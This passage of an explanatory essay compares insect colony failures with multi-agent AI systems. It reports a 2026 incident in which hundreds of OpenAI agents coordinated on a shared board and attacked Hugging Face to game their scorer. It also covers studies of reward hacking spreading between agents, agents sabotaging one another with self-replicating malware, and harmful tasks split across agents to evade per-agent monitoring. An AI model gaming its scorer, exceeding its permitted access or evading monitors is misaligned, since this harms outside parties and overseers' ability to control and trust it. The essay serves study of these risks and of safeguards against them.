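They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring abilities or goals that its members lack) and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

Nearly all the insect failures are miscoordination, as are the debates that end with a wrong answer. The flash crash is harder to classify, because the traders were competing but prices could collapse without anyone intending harm. "Destabilising dynamics", the factor that covers runaway feedback, describes it better than any of the three types. Ant mills and hive collapse would also come under this factor.

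In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated extensively on something nobody had asked them to do. The incident fits the category of collusion, unlike any of the insect cases.

### How did 700 agents come to join one attack?

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model.

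Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to get a passing score without solving them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could read one another's questions, results and requests on the board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When an agent posted a useful result, the others could build on it.

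Early on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The rest kept going until Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

The agents harmed outsiders and also did badly by their own standard. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how each of them had obtained its answer. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out answers that would have passed, but they spent days trying to defeat the check they had imagined.

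This mistake is the part of the incident most like an ant mill. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it normally could not tell the others whether it had passed. The board filled with the agents' own theories and very little information about the real scorer. But the assumption came from a published paper about the test, and many agents could have drawn the same wrong conclusion by reading it separately.

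The incident also had features that no insect colony has. One agent sent roughly 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as an organisation with a sprawling hierarchy. METR is more cautious. It relied on AI systems to read most of the records and warns that these systems may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

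### Did the agents recruit one another?

Agents probably came up with the idea of a message board independently. Another board was in use about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board did not know about it. OpenAI's agents had also improvised boards during training since May. Copies of one model, stuck on similar impossible tasks and using the same software, could easily arrive at the same idea.

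The agents' personal mailboxes show that members of one group can both invent the same thing independently and copy it from each other. One agent set up a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent seems to have come up with the same idea independently. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied the design.

Separate discovery explains the attack itself much less well. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's systems, and over 90% took part afterwards. It is very unlikely that so many agents found the same opening independently within a few hours. Some also gave the others' behaviour as a reason to continue, including one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

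Even so, a rapid rise in numbers doesn't prove positive feedback. If hundreds of agents read the same post and each decides to act on it, participation jumps even though no agent is responding to how many others have joined. The two processes should produce different curves. If all the agents respond to a single post, they join at a rate proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share that have already joined, so the rate is highest at the start. If agents that have joined recruit the rest, the rate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when half have joined.

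The timing fits recruitment slightly better. The first agent found the opening at about 04:40 on 11 July, participation began to climb quickly around 06:00, and joining peaked between about 08:00 and 09:00. But agents did not all read the board at once, further results appeared during those hours, and METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

METR also used an AI system to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

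| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them therefore had their own reason to join, and only a minority seemed to be responding to an assignment or a wish to help. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The labels also can't be used to separate the two processes, because an agent looking for information about the scorer may have turned to Hugging Face only after reading about it on the board.

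Agents also posted some negative feedback on the board. When one agent ended its own run with a risky experiment, others warned against repeating it, much as Pharaoh's ants mark a branch that leads nowhere. Another agent asked on the board whether to email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the plan when a second agent objected. But ethical doubts rarely restrained the agents, and doubts about the attack as a whole did little to slow it.

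The evidence is therefore strong that information on the board drew agents into the attack. Positive feedback probably contributed too, since more attackers produced more results and each result attracted more attackers, but the records don't show how much. Researchers could measure this by giving fresh copies of the model the same posted result in a sealed test environment and telling only some of them that hundreds of other agents had already joined.

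## How far does the comparison with AI agents hold?

The insect cases suggest an argument about AI agents:

1. Insect groups can fail even though every member follows a rule that normally works well.
2. They fail because members copy one another and too little corrects the copying.
3. AI agents that read one another's outputs also copy.
4. Therefore, testing agents one at a time cannot show that a population of them is safe.

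Several writers have published this conclusion, though most don't base it on insects. Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming game, argues in *AI: the swarm is here* that testing each part of a system doesn't necessarily test the whole. His examples of failure are banks that look sound individually and drivers whose sensible habits produce traffic waves; he mentions ant colonies only as a success. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists feedback loops and cascades among the failures that single-agent measures cannot fully capture.

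Writers who do start from insects draw different lessons. Houston (2026), in *Ant Colonies in the Machine*, compares agents that follow earlier agents' posts to ants on a trail, but he worries that such colonies will work too well. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, starts with swarms of bees and turns to swarms of agents. He would outlaw large swarms of agents because he doubts that people can keep track of more than about ten. O'Reilly's *What Ants Teach Us About AI Alignment* presents ant colonies as a model to imitate and says they are not prone to mass hysteria. Ant mills look like a counterexample to that claim, but nobody seems to have based an argument about AI on them.

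### Do the premises hold?

Insects do fail while following good rules, but copying explains only some of these failures, including ant mills and trail lock-in. Ants carrying a load and honeybee scouts can get stuck because they copy one another too little, and a hive can collapse without any copying when young bees replace dead foragers. It is therefore safer to attribute the failures to interaction in general.

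AI agents can copy one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment on how songs become popular, using 168,480 agents in place of people, in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group did not see other agents' recommendations, while 16 groups saw a running count of recommendations for every song.

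Agents that couldn't see the counts ranked the songs nearly the same way however the researchers grouped them. When agents could see the counts, groups of the same model settled on different favourites. The agents' recommendations also departed further from independent judgement than people's had, about nine times as far when the songs were in random order and four times as far when the most popular came first. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs with more appeal, but the agents' choices did not consistently do so.

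The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and chose how many songs to sample. Taste in songs also has no right answer, and agents may do better on questions that have one. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, concludes that language-model agents exchanging opinions tend to converge on the accurate answer, because the models already lean towards it.

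Bad behaviour can spread by copying too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to break the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, but Claude reported the faulty test every time. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that cheating spread to some leading models through code they used as a reference, but that most of the openly available models hardly ever adopted it.

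Designers can't always prevent copying by keeping agents apart. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents with access to a shared store can coordinate through it even when nobody has told them that other agents use it.

### What can tests of single agents show?

A mathematical proof supports the conclusion independently of the insect evidence. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when alone but unsafe together. This proves that individual safety does not guarantee group safety, but it does not show that real agents often form such pairs.

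Testing every new agent alongside a trusted one doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026). Suppose agents are points on a line, and two agents are safe together if they are at most one unit apart. Agents at −1 and 1 are each safe with a trusted agent at 0, but not with each other. If testers use two trusted agents, at −0.5 and 0.5, only agents between those points pass, and any two of them are safe together. But this stricter test also rejects an agent at 0.8, which might never have met an agent it was unsafe with.

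Still, a test of one agent can reveal something about a group if the agent sees messages like those the group would produce. Such tests helped explain why Llama 3.1 groups always settled on the letter M. But it is hard to know in advance what those messages will be. Testing a small group may not be enough, because *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can magnify, create or overturn biases, and that these effects change nonlinearly as groups grow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the complete system for many rounds in a realistic sandbox, but acknowledges that this is harder.

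Groups can also defeat checks on individual agents without any copying. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers had Claude split harmful tasks into harmless-looking pieces and passed these to separate agents. Anderson uses this case to show that monitoring each agent separately can miss what the group is doing.

### Which differences make AI agents safer than ants?

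An ant in a mill cannot work out that she is walking in a circle, but an AI agent can at least reason about what its group is doing, and this seems to help. In the song experiment, models that reason before answering strayed less than half as far from independent judgement as the others. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic study in which some agents ended an escalating conflict after discovering that their opponents were following different instructions.

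But reasoning did not make the song groups reliably correct themselves, and it can become part of the feedback. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in every record of its reasoning. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

Memory can also both help and hurt. An agent with a complete record could notice that it was repeating itself, but a language model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents rely on summaries. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes an agent that expected to treat its own notes "as though the compression is lossless". An error in those notes could then mislead the agent day after day. Even good memory doesn't always help, since black garden ants' memories can keep a colony at a poor feeder.

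People can redesign AI agents or switch them off, which nobody can do for a wild colony. This is probably the biggest advantage, but it only helps if someone notices the problem. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared its agents' original message board without recognizing what it was, and that the agents eventually set one up again.

### Which differences make them riskier?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes even if they never interact. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

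AI agents can also act faster than the people supervising them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that systems with more fast-moving agents may be less stable. But if agents copied and corrected one another twice as fast, they would reach the same result in half the time. The danger is that copying speeds up while correction still depends on people. Language models aren't always fast. In *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025), a simulated flock run by a language model needed about 300 times as much computing time as one run by simple rules.

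Finally, natural selection has removed insect colonies whose rules failed too often, and AI agents have no such history. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and ant mills still occur despite selection. Developers do train agents to work in teams, which might eventually play a similar role but could also reinforce the wrong habits. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they came to defer to other agents.

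### Would the insects' safeguards work for AI agents?

Ant trails evaporate, but the shared documents, code and task lists that agents use do not. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), on software agents that coordinate through blockchain records, notes that agents can keep wasting work indefinitely on an expired task that is still marked as open. It proposes expiry dates, or rewards that shrink as a task ages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) adds a form of evaporation to a piece of work that several agents improve together.

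This safeguard has limits in ants, because the ants following a bad trail renew it as fast as it evaporates. An expiry date that resets whenever an agent uses an entry would have the same weakness. A better rule would be for an entry to expire unless an agent checks it again, although checking takes extra work and some useful warnings would still disappear.

The equivalent of crowding among AI agents is a limit on how many may pursue one lead. Engineers already use similar negative feedback on the internet, where a computer sends more data only after receiving acknowledgements that earlier data got through. The World Economic Forum's *Two lessons from ant colony organization* (2016) compares this to foraging ants. The internet example is good evidence that such limits can control traffic, but not that they improve a group's judgement. A limit would slow work on good leads as much as on bad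 ones.

**Random exploration.** A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of temperature on copies of a small model answering questions with two possible answers, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They measured the correlation between the copies' errors, where 1 would mean that the copies always made the same errors and 0 that their errors were unrelated.

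| Temperature | Correlation between copies' errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 71% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 62% |

Moderate randomness therefore does little harm, but enough randomness to make the copies nearly independent also makes them perform worse. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy.

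Looking at more options may be a better way to explore. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent examine 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear, and the agents had to read three times as many lyrics.

A honeybee scout inspects a cavity herself before she dances for it. The agents in the song experiment also read the lyrics before recommending a song, but they could see its popularity count at the same time. Hiding the counts made the results much more consistent, which suggests that agents should record their own verdict before seeing anyone else's. However, each agent then repeats work and cannot use what the others have learned.

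The inspection also has to involve something outside the group. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how the cooperating agents in a system called ChatDev kept confirming one another's errors because they had no objective feedback. Jeremy McEntire, an engineer interviewed by Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News, warns that agents in a factory could approve a faulty batch because its paperwork looks right.

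### Can a quorum backfire?

A quorum for AI agents would require a certain number of them to approve an action before it goes ahead. This works badly if the agents are copies of one model. In the tests by Begin and colleagues, the errors of ten copies had a correlation of about 0.70. For *N* agents with correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent agents is

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

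Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent agents, and the limit for any number of copies is 1/*ρ*, also about 1.4. In practice, markets of 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than one agent.

Suppose that each agent wrongly approves a harmful action 20% of the time and that the quorum is eight out of ten. If the agents' errors are independent, the group approves the action about once in 13,000 cases. Now suppose that all ten give the same answer 70% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which produces a correlation of 0.70. The group then approves the action 14% of the time. People may trust the quorum far more than a single agent even though it is only slightly safer.

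Mixing two models raised the equivalent number of independent agents to about 2.2. Larger models from different companies may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations overstate how much the models share mistakes, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

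Groups can also include programs that aren't language models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes 21 investment agents, warns that a shared model could turn them into "a single hidden bet" and recommends adding conventional algorithms as well as different models.

Another weakness of a fixed quorum, for AI agents as for honeybees, is that rival groups can each reach it. Requiring a majority of all the agents would prevent this, but the group might then take longer to decide or never decide.

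### What about inhibition between rivals?

An AI system could let agents challenge or suspend one another's proposals, as honeybee scouts use stop signals against rival sites. Stop signals have worked in robot swarms, but the closest test with language models is probably debate. Begin and colleagues found that ten debating agents, one of them instructed to mislead the others, were right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent working alone. With nine misleading agents, accuracy fell to 44%.

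A bee's stop signal only shortens a dance, but inhibition could do more damage among AI agents that can attack one another. Anderson reports that when Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase, they sometimes sabotaged each other with self-replicating malware. A safe equivalent of the stop signal would let an agent pause support for a proposal but not disable the agent that made it.

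### Are there better models than insects?

The insect analogy can suggest hypotheses about AI agents, but it can't show that they will behave like insects. Other fields describe some AI failures better, as economics does for correlated mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same errors. This can happen without any interaction between the decision-makers, so the insect comparison doesn't cover it.

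Engineering offers ways to detect and correct a stuck group. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) identifies three stable but poor states in simulated conversations, including one where an agent agrees too readily and one where the discussion makes no progress. A feedback controller, which keeps adjusting a system towards a target, detected and corrected all three. For cheating that spreads from agent to agent, an epidemic may be the better comparison, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses it.

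Some critics think the insect comparison underestimates AI agents. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents in the July 2026 attack acted as a tribe, not a swarm. They invented commands such as HOLD and VETO, and created identity badges when impostors began posting messages. Unlike ants in one colony, agents from different companies may have competing interests and no law or reputation to restrain them, so Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, turn to political philosophy.

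Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, argues that an ordinary "agent swarm" is mostly a way of managing prompts, in which a main program hands out parts of a job. He later added that this description could mislead readers about the Hugging Face attack. The comparison with insects is of little use where agents report only to a main program and never see one another's work.

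The comparison is most useful where agents build on one another's results, because researchers can repeat the ant experiments with them almost unchanged. They could let a group of agents settle on an adequate solution, then give a few of them a better one, and compare the result with groups that had both solutions from the start. The first groups would show lock-in if they kept the worse solution more often. Repeating the test with expiring messages, hidden vote counts or a mixture of models would show which safeguards help a group switch to the better solution.
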